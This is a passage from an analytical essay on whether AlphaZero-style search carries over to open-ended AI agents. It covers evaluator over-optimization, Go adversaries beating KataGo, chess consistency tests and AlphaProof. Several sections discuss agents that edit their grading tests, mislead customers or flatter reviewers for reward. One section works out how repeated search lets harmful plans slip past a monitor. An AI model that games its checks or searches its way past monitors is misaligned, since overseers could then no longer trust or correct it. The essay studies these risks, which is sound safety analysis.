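The commenter who defended the cache view gave another reason to expect search to matter outside games. A chess program that searches enough can keep beating a copy of itself that searches less, although both use the same frozen network. A safety test of the network alone would miss this difference. By the same reasoning, testing a language model on single answers may underestimate an agent that runs the model thousands of times and selects among the results.

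But the loop works only if the selected answer is better than the model's first attempt. In AlphaZero, each round adds new results from finished games. An agent that writes reports needs a substitute for those results, most obviously a learned evaluator.

In the earlier example of 100 drafts, suppose the evaluator wrongly gives confident tone as much weight as sound analysis, and the two vary independently. The winning draft is then about 1.77 points above average on each. If the model learns to write drafts like the winner, with the same spread as before, both averages rise by 1.77 in every round. Suppose also that each point of confident tone misleads readers enough to cancel 1.2 points of analysis. True quality then falls by about 0.35 a round, while the score rises by 3.55. A chess network with a comparable bias would start losing games, and training on those losses would correct the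 bias.

People could supply the missing judgement by dividing the work into steps small enough to check, but then the difficulty lies in dividing it well. If one bad step spoils a 100-step task and checkers judge each step correctly 98% of the time, they have only a 13% chance of judging every step correctly. This assumes that their mistakes are independent and that they check each step only once, so careful checkers could do much better. They would still need to know that the steps together do what the task requires.

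Some participants in the discussion doubted that game-playing programs are a good guide to language models. One pointed out that AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, needed a massive amount of reinforcement learning to reach a level somewhat below the best human players. Another replied that AlphaStar was specialised, had a readily available reward signal and had far less human material to imitate than a language model does. If imitation takes language models most of the way to human ability, an AlphaZero-style loop has less to add.

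### Rewards from measured results

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They credit human data with the generality of today's language models, but they predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience.

TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* summarises a three-era history of the field, in which AlphaGo belongs to an era of simulation, GPT-3 began an era of human data, and AlphaProof opened the era of experience in 2024. AlphaProof is an awkward example for open-ended agents because a proof checker verifies whether it has succeeded. Most work has no such checker, so an agent learning from experience needs another source of reward.

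One possibility is to reward agents for measured consequences, such as revenue for a sales agent or exam results for a tutoring agent. Unlike a learned score, these measurements can correct errors that the agent and its evaluator share. For example, an evaluator that overrates confident sales plans will keep overrating them, but revenue will fall when such a plan fails, whatever the evaluator predicted.

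AlphaZero's win condition both scores final positions during search and provides labels for training. A measurement such as next quarter's revenue can only provide the labels, because it isn't available while the agent is comparing plans. The search has to use an estimate instead. MuZero also searches without checking outcomes, and it matched AlphaZero.

However, MuZero had plenty of labels. AlphaZero's chess training produced about 1,360 results a second. A company gets four quarterly revenue figures a year, and they depend on many things besides the agent. Suppose a better plan raises revenue by 1%, while revenue varies by about 10% from quarter to quarter for unrelated reasons. The company would need about 800 quarters under each plan to tell the better one from the old one with ordinary statistical confidence. A business with thousands of similar shops could run the comparison in months,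 but a company deciding whether to enter a new market gets only one result.

The other objection is that a measurement may not match what the developers want. Revenue, for example, also rises when an agent misleads customers. Developers can penalise the cheating they find, and this may work well for flagrant lies, since a transcript often shows that the agent lied. But if nobody detects the deception, training rewards it in the same way as good salesmanship.

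TechRepublic says AlphaProof's developers taught it "to want certain rewards", the inference that Turner rejects. But he doesn't conclude that training on results is safe. His essay excludes systems that people deliberately train to be agents. When a commenter asked about training a powerful model for a very long time on the results of varied tasks, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea, saying "You train for agency, you might well get agency". The remaining dispute is over which goals such an agent would have.

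### Plans that only look good

AlphaZero searches for moves that its network scores highly. If an agent searches in the same way for plans that a supervisor (a person or another model) will approve, it may find plans that exploit the supervisor's mistakes. Such over-optimization can also happen by accident, when a few drafts contain a rare flaw that the supervisor rates highly. The danger is greater when the agent searches for approval, because it can keep revising a bad plan until it passes.

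The danger grows with the number of attempts the agent gets. If a monitor catches 99% of harmful plans, a single harmful plan has a 1% chance of getting through. If the agent can try 100 versions of the plan, and the monitor's misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 versions, it is over 99%.

This question came up in the discussion of Turner's essay, after one participant suggested using a second copy of the same underlying model as a monitor. The monitor should understand whatever the agent was doing, the argument went, because the two would be equally capable. The commenter who had defended the cache view objected that equal capability isn't enough, because the agent would usually run with more search than the monitor, and selecting samples the monitor didn't reject would produce increasingly deceptive ones. A harmful project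 might also consist of many steps that each look innocent.

The first participant answered that the monitor would check every action in the search, with the same information as the agent. If it found a problem, it would halt the agent and refer the action to a person. In the example, an agent that has to stop after its first rejected plan gets only one attempt, so the harmful plan passes 1% of the time. The 63% figure applies to a system that silently discards rejected plans and tries again, as an ordinary search does with low-scoring moves.

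Monitors also reject harmless plans, so halting will sometimes stop the search unnecessarily. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, an agent that considers a million actions will trigger a thousand false alarms. A developer under pressure to finish the project may then let the search continue after each rejection. The proposal also helps little against harm that neither the monitor nor the people reviewing its alarms can recognise.

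A developer could instead limit the search, for example by comparing ten ordinary plans rather than evolving one over thousands of revisions. The agent is then less likely to find the evaluator's weak points, but it also loses some of the improvement that made search attractive. Chess does not require this compromise at a finished position, because the rule for checkmate gives the correct result for any arrangement of pieces.

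### When the agent can affect its judge

No legal move in chess changes what counts as checkmate, but an agent working on a company's computers may be able to edit the tests that grade its code or persuade the person who reviews its work. A commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* made the general point that "Only self-contained artificial goals are safe from the world". If something in the world defines an agent's goal, other things in the world can alter that goal, including the agent itself and mistakes by the people in charge.

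| What judges the work | How the agent could affect the judgement | When the result arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for checkmate | It can't | During the search and at the end of the game |
| Tests stored with the code | Edit the tests | Within minutes |
| Quarterly revenue | Mislead customers or bring sales forward | Months later |
| A fixed learned evaluator | Find work that it overrates | At once |
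| A person's approval | Flatter or deceive the person | Hours or days later |

Suppose an agent can either repair a program, with a 70% chance that the repair works and the tests pass, or edit the tests so that they certainly pass. If it ranks plans by the test report it expects, editing scores 1 and repairing scores 0.7, and more search won't change that ranking. If it ranks plans by whether the program will work, repairing scores 0.7 and editing scores 0. The agent chooses coherently in both cases. A chess program doesn't have this choice, because it can't get a win recorded without winning.

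A developer would prefer the second agent, but that agent has to judge for itself whether the program will work. If the developer trains it on test reports, training rewards it whenever it happens to edit the tests. A commenter on Turner's essay argued that training would strongly reinforce such tampering and might produce an agent that explicitly pursues reward. Even rare accidents could be enough to start this, since an agent that edits the tests in one attempt out of 10,000 will be rewarded for it about 100 times in a training run of a million attempts.

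Turner distinguishes agents that tamper with their tests because training rewarded it from agents that decide on their own to go after their reward. He discusses an OpenAI experiment in which a program learned to drive in circles in a boat-racing game. Training had directly rewarded the circling, so in his view the example is poor evidence about an agent that was never rewarded for tampering. If agents tamper mainly because training rewarded it, developers can do a lot to prevent it by putting the tests out of reach during training. But if a capable planner can work out for itself that tampering would increase its reward, developers would have to keep the tests out of reach for as long as the agent runs.

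Making an evaluator unchangeable protects it from interference but also makes its errors permanent. The rules of chess can stay fixed because they contain no mistakes about who has won. The commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* argued that a goal built from simulated people would be safe from outside influence if nothing in the world could update it, but would still contain those people's mistakes. Developers who want to correct a learned evaluator need some way to change it, and an agent may be able to influence whatever they use.

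### Whether capable agents need to be coherent

All of these arguments assume that future agents will pursue goals with some consistency. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists three reasons people expect this, as part of a case she then criticises. The reasons are that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, that training may produce it unintentionally, and that "coherence arguments" may imply that agents with some goal-directedness will acquire more.

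The usual coherence argument is that an agent with incoherent preferences can be exploited. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta, and pasta to soup might pay a pound for each swap to a dish he prefers. After three swaps he has the dish he started with and is three pounds poorer. An agent that noticed such losses would have a reason to remove the cycle from its preferences.

This argument gives an agent a reason to repair inconsistencies that cause it losses. It has little bearing on inconsistencies that nobody exploits, and the diner could also protect himself by refusing the third swap. The argument also doesn't determine what the repaired preferences would be, because he could break the cycle by changing his mind about any of the three pairs.

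*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* questions whether assuming a goal is the best way to predict what a capable system will do. People may describe a system as pursuing a goal mainly because they don't know how it works. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, learned by playing against itself. Someone who knows this, and not just that the program is trying to win, can predict that it will respond badly to tactics that never came up in those games, such as standing still to turn invisible.

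Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They examine a proposal to measure it by how well the assumption that an agent is maximising a particular utility predicts its choices. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores higher than one that wanders at random. But if the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting it, and wandering looks the same as searching. It is also unclear how finely to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or not to be hungry, and its behaviour in one maze may fit all three.

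Board games remove much of the ambiguity about which goal an agent is pursuing. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of winning a tennis match versus winning it by a certain margin. In Go, developers can tell the two goals apart by offering a program a choice between a safer win and a bigger one, and they know which goal the training rewarded. For an agent asked to improve a company's customer service, the possible goals include satisfied customers, high survey scores and fewer complaints, and no rule determines which of them counts. Developers can still create situations where these goals conflict and see what the agent does, but their conclusions will depend on which goals they thought to compare.

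Even if capable agents don't become coherent by themselves, people may make them so. A commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* argued that people will be tempted to build agents that pursue goals on their behalf, and that others will build similar agents to compete with or defend against these. The essay's author agreed, but thought this left other solutions open besides working out how to align an agent that pursues goals. Another commenter guessed that agents that don't mainly pursue goals could also defend well against those that do, and might be easier to align.

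Turner doubts that current language models will develop dangerous goals unprompted. However, his first listed worry is that people will use "scaffolding and other tricks" to turn them into agents and set them to work on large projects. Scaffolding is software that runs a model repeatedly, stores its notes and gives it tools. It can keep giving the model the same written instruction for weeks, even if the model would otherwise lose track of it within an hour. Such an agent could be persistent without containing anything as definite as a rule for checkmate, since the model still has to interpret the instruction each time.

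## Experiments on chess and Go programs

Board games are well suited to measuring coherence because the rules determine which positions are equivalent and who has won. Researchers have searched chess programs for evaluations that contradict each other and trained opponents to beat a particular Go program. Both methods expose failures in programs that play far better than any person.

### How often a chess program contradicts itself

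Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a neural network with MCTS, as AlphaZero does. It scores each position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to +1, a certain win. Nobody knows the correct score for most chess positions, but the rules imply that some pairs of positions are worth the same. This gave the researchers four checks:

- Rotated or reflected boards: if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, turning or reflecting the board doesn't change anybody's chances.
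- Swapped colours: if White and Black exchange arrangements and turns, the player to move has the same chances as before.
- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it.
- Recommended moves: if Leela's favourite move really is the best one, playing it shouldn't change the score.

The last check allows for small changes, since the result becomes less uncertain as a game goes on.

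Leela examined 400 positions, or nodes, for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. The rotation check used 200,000 artificial positions with eight pieces each. The other checks used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. The table gives the share of cases in which two scores differed by more than a given amount when they should have matched.

| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
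|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected boards | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If two scores that should be equal differ by 0.25, at least one is wrong by 0.125 or more, although the check can't show which. Contradictions of this size are rare, but a game contains many decisions. If 0.2% of Leela's recommended moves fail the check, and the failures are independent, a game of 40 moves has about an 8% chance of containing at least one failure.

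Leela is most consistent when the colours are swapped, probably because its network always receives the board from the perspective of the side to move, so the two positions produce almost identical inputs. This consistency comes from how the designers present the board, so the network didn't have to learn it.

One of the worst failures came from a master-level game. Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, a new search put Black's chance at 0%, because the move lets White checkmate. The first search had missed this, and if Leela had been playing, it would have detected the checkmate only after moving.

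### How much search helps

Fluri and colleagues repeated the check on recommended moves with different amounts of search. With a single node, Leela relies on its network alone.

| Nodes searched | Differences above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

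This is direct evidence that the composite is more consistent than its evaluator. A search of 400 nodes removes all but about one in 56 of the contradictions above 0.25. Further gains are slower, and an eightfold increase to 3,200 nodes cuts the remaining contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on their size. At that rate, halving the number of small contradictions takes nearly four times as much search, and halving the number of large ones takes a little over twice as much.

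Some of the improvement is almost automatic. Leela's score for a position is the average score of the positions it searched after the recommended move. Once it plays that move, the new search covers many of the same positions again, so the scores before and after the move are based on much of the same evidence.

Rotated boards are a harder test, because the search never compares a board with its rotation. When Leela's search grew from 400 to 1,600 nodes, differences above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.06% on recommended moves, but only from 0.6% to 0.4% on rotated boards.

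Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, one with a neural evaluator and one with an evaluator written by human experts. To match Leela's playing strength, the neural version needed to search 81,000 nodes and the hand-written version 4.1 million. They then reran the hand-written version with only 81,000 nodes. The table shows how often the scores differed by more than 0.25.

| Check | Neural evaluator, 81,000 nodes | Hand-written evaluator, 4.1 million nodes | Hand-written evaluator, 81,000 nodes |
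|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected boards | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |
| Recommended moves | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Forced moves | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Swapped colours | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |

(Stockfish reports a certain win or loss more readily than Leela does, so these figures aren't comparable with Leela's.)

The programs in the first two columns play about equally well, but the one with the cruder evaluator is more consistent on every check. It loses this advantage when it searches only 81,000 nodes. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluator. The comparison also shows that playing strength is a poor guide to consistency.

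The extra search reduced the hand-written version's failures on rotated boards tenfold, so search can fix even contradictions that it isn't designed to detect. These boards have only eight pieces, so a search of millions of nodes may often reach positions where the winner is obvious, in which case both orientations would get the correct score and therefore the same one.

Random sampling may understate the worst errors, so Fluri and colleagues also searched for them with a genetic algorithm. It started from 1,000 random boards, kept those whose scores changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees, and combined and altered them over 20 generations. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, 0.09% of the boards the algorithm tried gave differences above 0.75, nine times the rate in random sampling. Two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The algorithm found fewer small contradictions than random sampling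 because it selected for severe ones.

Search also makes programs play much better. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network, choosing moves without search, plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move (KataGo's measure of search, similar to AlphaZero's simulations), it is much stronger than the best human players. Search contributes even more than this comparison shows, because the network learned by imitating the results of earlier searches. DeepMind (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, which trained in this way starting from random play, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion.

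### Positions that training neglects

In the tic-tac-toe experiment mentioned earlier, Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games, about 90 for every legal position, yet some positions never came up in training.

The network's error on each position was the square of the gap between its value and the true one. Values run from −1 to +1, so the largest possible error is 4, and an error above 1 means the network favoured the wrong player. About 4% of legal positions had an error above 3, which means the network was confidently wrong about them. These errors did no harm in ordinary games, because the search corrected some of them and good play rarely leads to neglected positions.

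The researchers then looked for such positions in larger games by forcing AlphaZero to play the moves it rated worst. In 100,000 games of tic-tac-toe on a four-by-four board, they found more than 10,000 endgame positions that three separately trained networks all misjudged. The average error was 2.63, about the error from scoring a won position at −0.62. In Connect Four, they found more than 50,000 badly misjudged positions. A majority vote among several networks wouldn't catch an error that all of them share.

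Outcome labels do correct these errors if training reaches the right positions. When Grupen and colleagues started each tic-tac-toe game from a random legal position, the errors above 3 disappeared. But this works only in a game small enough for training to visit every position many times.

The network's recommended moves still disagreed with its values after this training, and by their measure the disagreement was worse than before. They turned the values of the next positions into move probabilities, with each move's probability proportional to e^v, and calculated how far these were from the program's own probabilities π:

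D = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / π_v(a))

Here π_v(a) is the probability that the values imply for move a. If the two sets of probabilities are identical, D is zero.

However, D can be well above zero even for a perfect network. Suppose a player has one winning move and four losing ones, and the network values all five correctly. The formula gives the winning move a probability of only 65%, because no value can exceed 1. A program that always plays the winning move then gets a D of 0.43. The badly misjudged Connect Four positions had an average D of 0.98. So some of the disagreement that remained after random starts may come from the measure. The cases where the network recommends a winning move but predicts a loss are contradictions under any measure.

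Grupen and colleagues reduced both problems by changing the training. The program sometimes chose its moves by comparing the network's values for the next positions, so errors in those values affected its play. For each position, it also trained on the rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy whose score differed most from the original's. On the misjudged four-by-four positions, the average error fell from 2.63 to 1.20.

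The second change depends on knowing that the copy must have the same result as the original. A developer could similarly train a learned evaluator of reports to give the same score to two reports that differ only in formatting. But this won't help if the evaluator overrates both reports equally.

### Training an opponent against KataGo

Neglected positions do more damage when an opponent can steer the game towards them. Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. Each adversary learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It used an AlphaZero-style search, with KataGo's own network predicting KataGo's replies. The adversary could run that network on any position without seeing the network's parameters.

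An untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn little, so training began against an early version of KataGo. As the adversary improved, it played stronger versions, and then versions given more search.

One adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. An exact rule could fix this weakness because a program can use the rules of Go to check when passing is safe.

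Another adversary, trained against the corrected program with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's network doesn't detect that the ring is in danger, but a human amateur can see the danger and avoid it.

Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games to this adversary. With 4,096 visits per move, it lost 95.7% of 1,052 games. Wang and colleagues also tested much longer searches, using the original KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. They played only 50 games at each setting, so the 95% interval around the 72% figure runs from about 58% to 84%. Search reduces the losses, but KataGo still loses most games even with an impractical amount of it.

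For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring. Averaging doesn't help, because the network misjudges every position before the capture in much the same way. The score changes only when the search gets close to the capture, and the search probably gives few visits to moves that the network rates as harmless.

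KataGo, unlike the diner with cyclic preferences, may rank winning above losing at every move and still lose because its predictions are wrong. Making an agent's preferences consistent therefore wouldn't be enough to make it hard to exploit.

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so a single rating of playing strength can't describe all three results. Testing KataGo only against strong, conventional players would not have revealed its weakness against the adversary.

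Two other superhuman Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a replica of AlphaZero. Their trained opponent won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica searched with 800 visits per move.

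### Three attempted defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions that arise in the ring attack as starting points for 0.08% of the program's training games. This soon worked against the existing adversary, which lost all 50 games to a later version of KataGo that used just 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

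In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger defences would last. For each defence, they trained new adversaries against the finished program.

| Defence | What changes | Wins for a new adversary at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks | More training games start from positions that arise in the attacks | 56% |
| Repeated attack and defence | KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other, for nine rounds | 42% |
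| A different network | A vision transformer replaces KataGo's convolutional network | 78% |

The first of these programs was the May 2024 version of KataGo. By then, its developer had added positions from several attacks. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. An adversary got it to give away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

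In the nine-round defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary it had met, but each new adversary found a slightly different version of the ring attack. KataGo had to learn to defend against each version almost separately, although people find them all about equally easy to defend against.

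A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's compute, also won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Search and extra training together can evidently stop some attacks that neither stops alone, although the adversary from the final round still won 42% of games when the program used 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer to test whether convolutional networks cause the weakness. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might learn a method for judging groups of stones that fails on large rings. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. The researchers trained theirs from scratch on its own games, and estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move. It had the same weakness, so convolutional networks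 can't be the whole explanation. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits an error that the copies share.

These results show a limit of training on outcome labels. Whenever KataGo lost a ring of stones, the score correctly reflected the loss, and training on such games corrected the particular mistakes in them. But KataGo still didn't learn the general lesson that an amateur picks up. Developers can at least see from losses in Go that something is wrong, whereas a learned evaluator with a similar weakness would record the failure as a success.

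Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be harder to achieve in open-ended work than in Go, where the rules are fixed and each player has a limited set of moves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But an agent that keeps revising a report to raise its score can find its evaluator's weaknesses without any opponent, so those weaknesses can matter even if most agents never face an opponent who has practised thousands of games against an exact copy of them.

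### Searching without the rules

Leela and KataGo can recognise a finished game, and they know exactly what position each move leads to. MuZero has to learn both. Schrittwieser and colleagues built it from three trained parts, which work as follows:

1. The first part turns the current board into a hidden state, a set of numbers that the rest of the program works with.
2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
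3. The third takes a hidden state and predicts the promising moves and the likely winner.

MCTS explores predicted hidden states, so the current position is the only real board it uses. Training only requires the hidden states to give accurate predictions of moves, values and rewards over the next five steps of real games, so they don't have to represent the pieces in any recognisable way.

In Go, MuZero was as strong as AlphaZero with the same thinking time, even though AlphaZero used the real rules and MuZero had to predict even the results of finished games. MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues then tested it with up to 10 seconds. Searching about 100 times longer than in training didn't visibly over-optimize the learned predictions. However, the test used ordinary games, in which KataGo also looked secure.

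Longer searches helped much less in Atari video games. MuZero's average score rose slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. It played well even with a single simulation, when it chose moves from its network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its predictions may be less accurate in Atari than in Go. Another possibility is that the network had already learned most of what search could add.

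He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, examined the accuracy of the predictions. They trained 30 copies of MuZero to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards that MuZero predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions really produced:

error = | (r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + …) − (u₀ + g·u₁ + g²·u₂ + …) |

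where r stands for the real rewards, u for the predicted ones and g for the discount.

MuZero's predictions became less accurate as the actions became less like those it had taken in training. This limits how far search can improve MuZero's behaviour, since a plan that is much better than its usual one is likely to be unfamiliar. A search that simply took the best-looking plan would also suffer from the optimizer's curse, meaning it would tend to choose plans whose value had been overestimated.

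The network's move probabilities partly protect the search from bad predictions. In the MCTS formula, a move with a probability of 10% gets ten times the exploration bonus of a 1% move that has been tried equally often, so the search stays mostly among familiar actions, where the predictions are more accurate. He et al. found that this reduced the harm. They didn't test board games, so their results don't explain MuZero's success in Go, but the same mechanism operates there.

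A developer could restrict an open-ended agent in a similar way, by making its search favour the kinds of plan that a model has learned from successful work. Like a limit on the amount of search, this would make the agent miss some real improvements. The protection is weaker when someone else affects what happens. In Go, the opponent makes half the moves, so KataGo can end up in unfamiliar positions without choosing any unfamiliar moves.

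### Separating search from the win condition

These experiments often change several things at once, so it is difficult to tell how much of a program's coherence comes from search and how much from the win condition.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Leela with different amounts of search | The network and the rules | The depth of lookahead and how often the search reaches a finished game |
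| AlphaZero and MuZero | Training on true results | MuZero's search has neither the rules of movement nor an outcome check |
| Tic-tac-toe training with normal and random starts | The rules and the method of search | Which positions receive outcome labels |
| KataGo against ordinary and specially trained opponents | KataGo | The positions it has to play |

Every learned evaluator in the table was trained on true results, so these comparisons don't show how search would affect an evaluator trained without them. Even the large drop in Leela's contradictions could have two causes, because a longer search both looks further ahead and reaches more checkmates and draws, whose scores are exact.

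Researchers could separate the effect of lookahead from that of the outcome check by switching off the outcome check in Leela's search, leaving the network unchanged, and repeating the consistency tests. If the contradictions fell as quickly as before, lookahead alone would explain the improvement. Researchers would also need to measure playing strength, since a program can become more consistent without choosing better moves.

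A more demanding experiment would train a chess network only on the scores of another, flawed network, then test whether adding search still improved its play. Such a network would be much closer to an agent that has only a learned evaluator. Chess would suit this experiment because researchers could see who won each game while withholding the results from the program.

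## AlphaProof, where a proof checker decides success

Formal proof is one of the few tasks outside board games with a test of success as exact as checkmate. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind modelled on AlphaZero, searches for proofs that Lean can check step by step.

### Proofs as moves

Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A complete Lean proof is a data structure that records the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. Lean's core, the kernel, checks that the structure is valid.

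People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, which are commands that each carry out a step of reasoning. For example, one tactic starts a proof by induction, and another solves a set of linear inequalities. After each tactic, Lean displays the available facts and the remaining goals. The proof is finished when no goals are left.

Hubert and colleagues treat this process as a one-player game. The position is Lean's current list of facts and goals, and a move is a tactic, which AlphaProof writes as text. An attempt ends when AlphaProof finds a complete proof or uses up its computing budget.

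This test of success needed safeguards to make it exact. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so AlphaProof's environment rejects any tactic that relies on it. The environment itself temporarily marks other goals as settled while AlphaProof works on one, and it uses a special axiom to switch from proving a statement to disproving it. If either shortcut remained in a finished proof, AlphaProof could "prove" false statements. Standard Lean therefore rechecks every finished proof from the beginning, and a separate command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

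### How the search works

A 3-billion-parameter network takes the current position and returns a list of tactics to try, along with an estimate of how many more tactics the proof needs. The search then grows a tree much as AlphaZero's does.

A chess program can consider every legal move, but the number of possible tactics is unlimited. The network therefore proposes a sample, and the search samples more at positions it visits often. The search can't find a proof that depends on a tactic the network never proposes.

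If a goal seems to be T tactics away from a proof, the search scores it at

Q = g^(T − 1)

where g is a discount slightly below 1. A goal that needs one more tactic scores 1, and more distant goals score less.

Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals. At an ordinary position, AlphaProof needs only one tactic that works, but after a split it has to prove every subgoal. Researchers call this structure an AND–OR tree. After a split, the search passes the value of the hardest subgoal up the tree. AlphaProof has no opponent, but this rule has a similar effect to the opponent's turn in minimax.

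### A proof with two subgoals

Suppose AlphaProof has to prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every whole number n. It uses one tactic to split the problem into two subgoals, proving that 2 divides n³ − n and proving that 3 does. The first subgoal needs two more tactics and the second needs five.

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, but after a split only the longest branch counts towards the total. Here the total is −1 − 5 = −6, although the proof contains eight tactics. If a different split gave two subgoals that needed four tactics each, the total would be −1 − 4 = −5, although the proof would contain nine tactics. AlphaProof's training therefore favours the second split, even though its proof is longer. Hubert and colleagues note that their rule encourages AlphaProof to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

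The search also uses the estimates to decide which subgoal to work on. With g = 0.99, the subgoals in the first split score 0.99 and 0.961. After a split, the search replaces Q with 1 − Q, which gives 0.010 and 0.039, so it tends to start with the harder subgoal. If that subgoal is impossible, AlphaProof hasn't wasted much time on the easier one.

The network's estimates may also be wrong. Suppose it estimates that the second subgoal is five tactics away when the approach leads nowhere. The search may spend its whole budget there and miss a proof it could have found another way. It can't finish with a false proof, because the kernel would reject it. Overrating a position made the program lose the game in the earlier chess example, whereas in AlphaProof the same mistake wastes time or leads the search to miss a proof.

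The estimates of length don't affect what counts as success either. The search stops at the first proof that the kernel accepts, even if a shorter one exists. So it would be misleading to describe AlphaProof as a search for the shortest proof, even though the reward penalises every tactic.

### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

| | AlphaZero playing chess | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One fixed position | A different statement each time |
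| Possible moves | A few dozen | Any text that Lean accepts as a tactic |
| Opponent | A copy of itself in training | None |
| What the value estimates | Who will win | Tactics remaining on the longest branch |
| When it commits to a move | After each search | Only once it has a whole proof |
| Exact check during search | Rules of the game | Lean's kernel |
| Training labels | Wins, draws and losses | Completed proofs and disproofs |

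AlphaZero has to commit to a move before it searches again, but AlphaProof keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt and commits to nothing until it has a complete proof. It can do this because Lean shows exactly what each tactic does and the search can return to any earlier position, whereas an agent that has emailed a supplier can't undo the email.

Chess also gives clearer information about failure, because a lost game is a definite result. When AlphaProof runs out of time, the statement may be false, true but too hard to prove, or impossible to settle from Lean's axioms. Hubert and colleagues discard these failed attempts, so the network learns its values only from positions on the way to a completed proof or disproof. With no examples labelled as dead ends, it may rate dead ends too highly, and the search then has to spend time exploring them to correct the error.

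### Training on millions of statements

AlphaZero can generate as many chess games as it needs from one starting position, but AlphaProof needed many statements to prove, and people had written far too few in Lean.

Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate mathematical problems written in ordinary language into Lean. It translated each of about 1 million problems many times, producing about 80 million formal statements. The translation used about 100,000 TPU days, where one TPU day is one of Google's AI processors running for a day. This was more computing than the main training run, which used about 80,000 TPU days.

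The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics. It then imitated about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. After that it learned from its own attempts. A program called the matchmaker picked a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. When AlphaProof failed, the matchmaker gave it more compute next time, up to a limit.

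By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations. Earlier versions couldn't match that even with vastly more search, so search alone evidently couldn't make up for a network that proposed poor tactics.

### More search and training on variants

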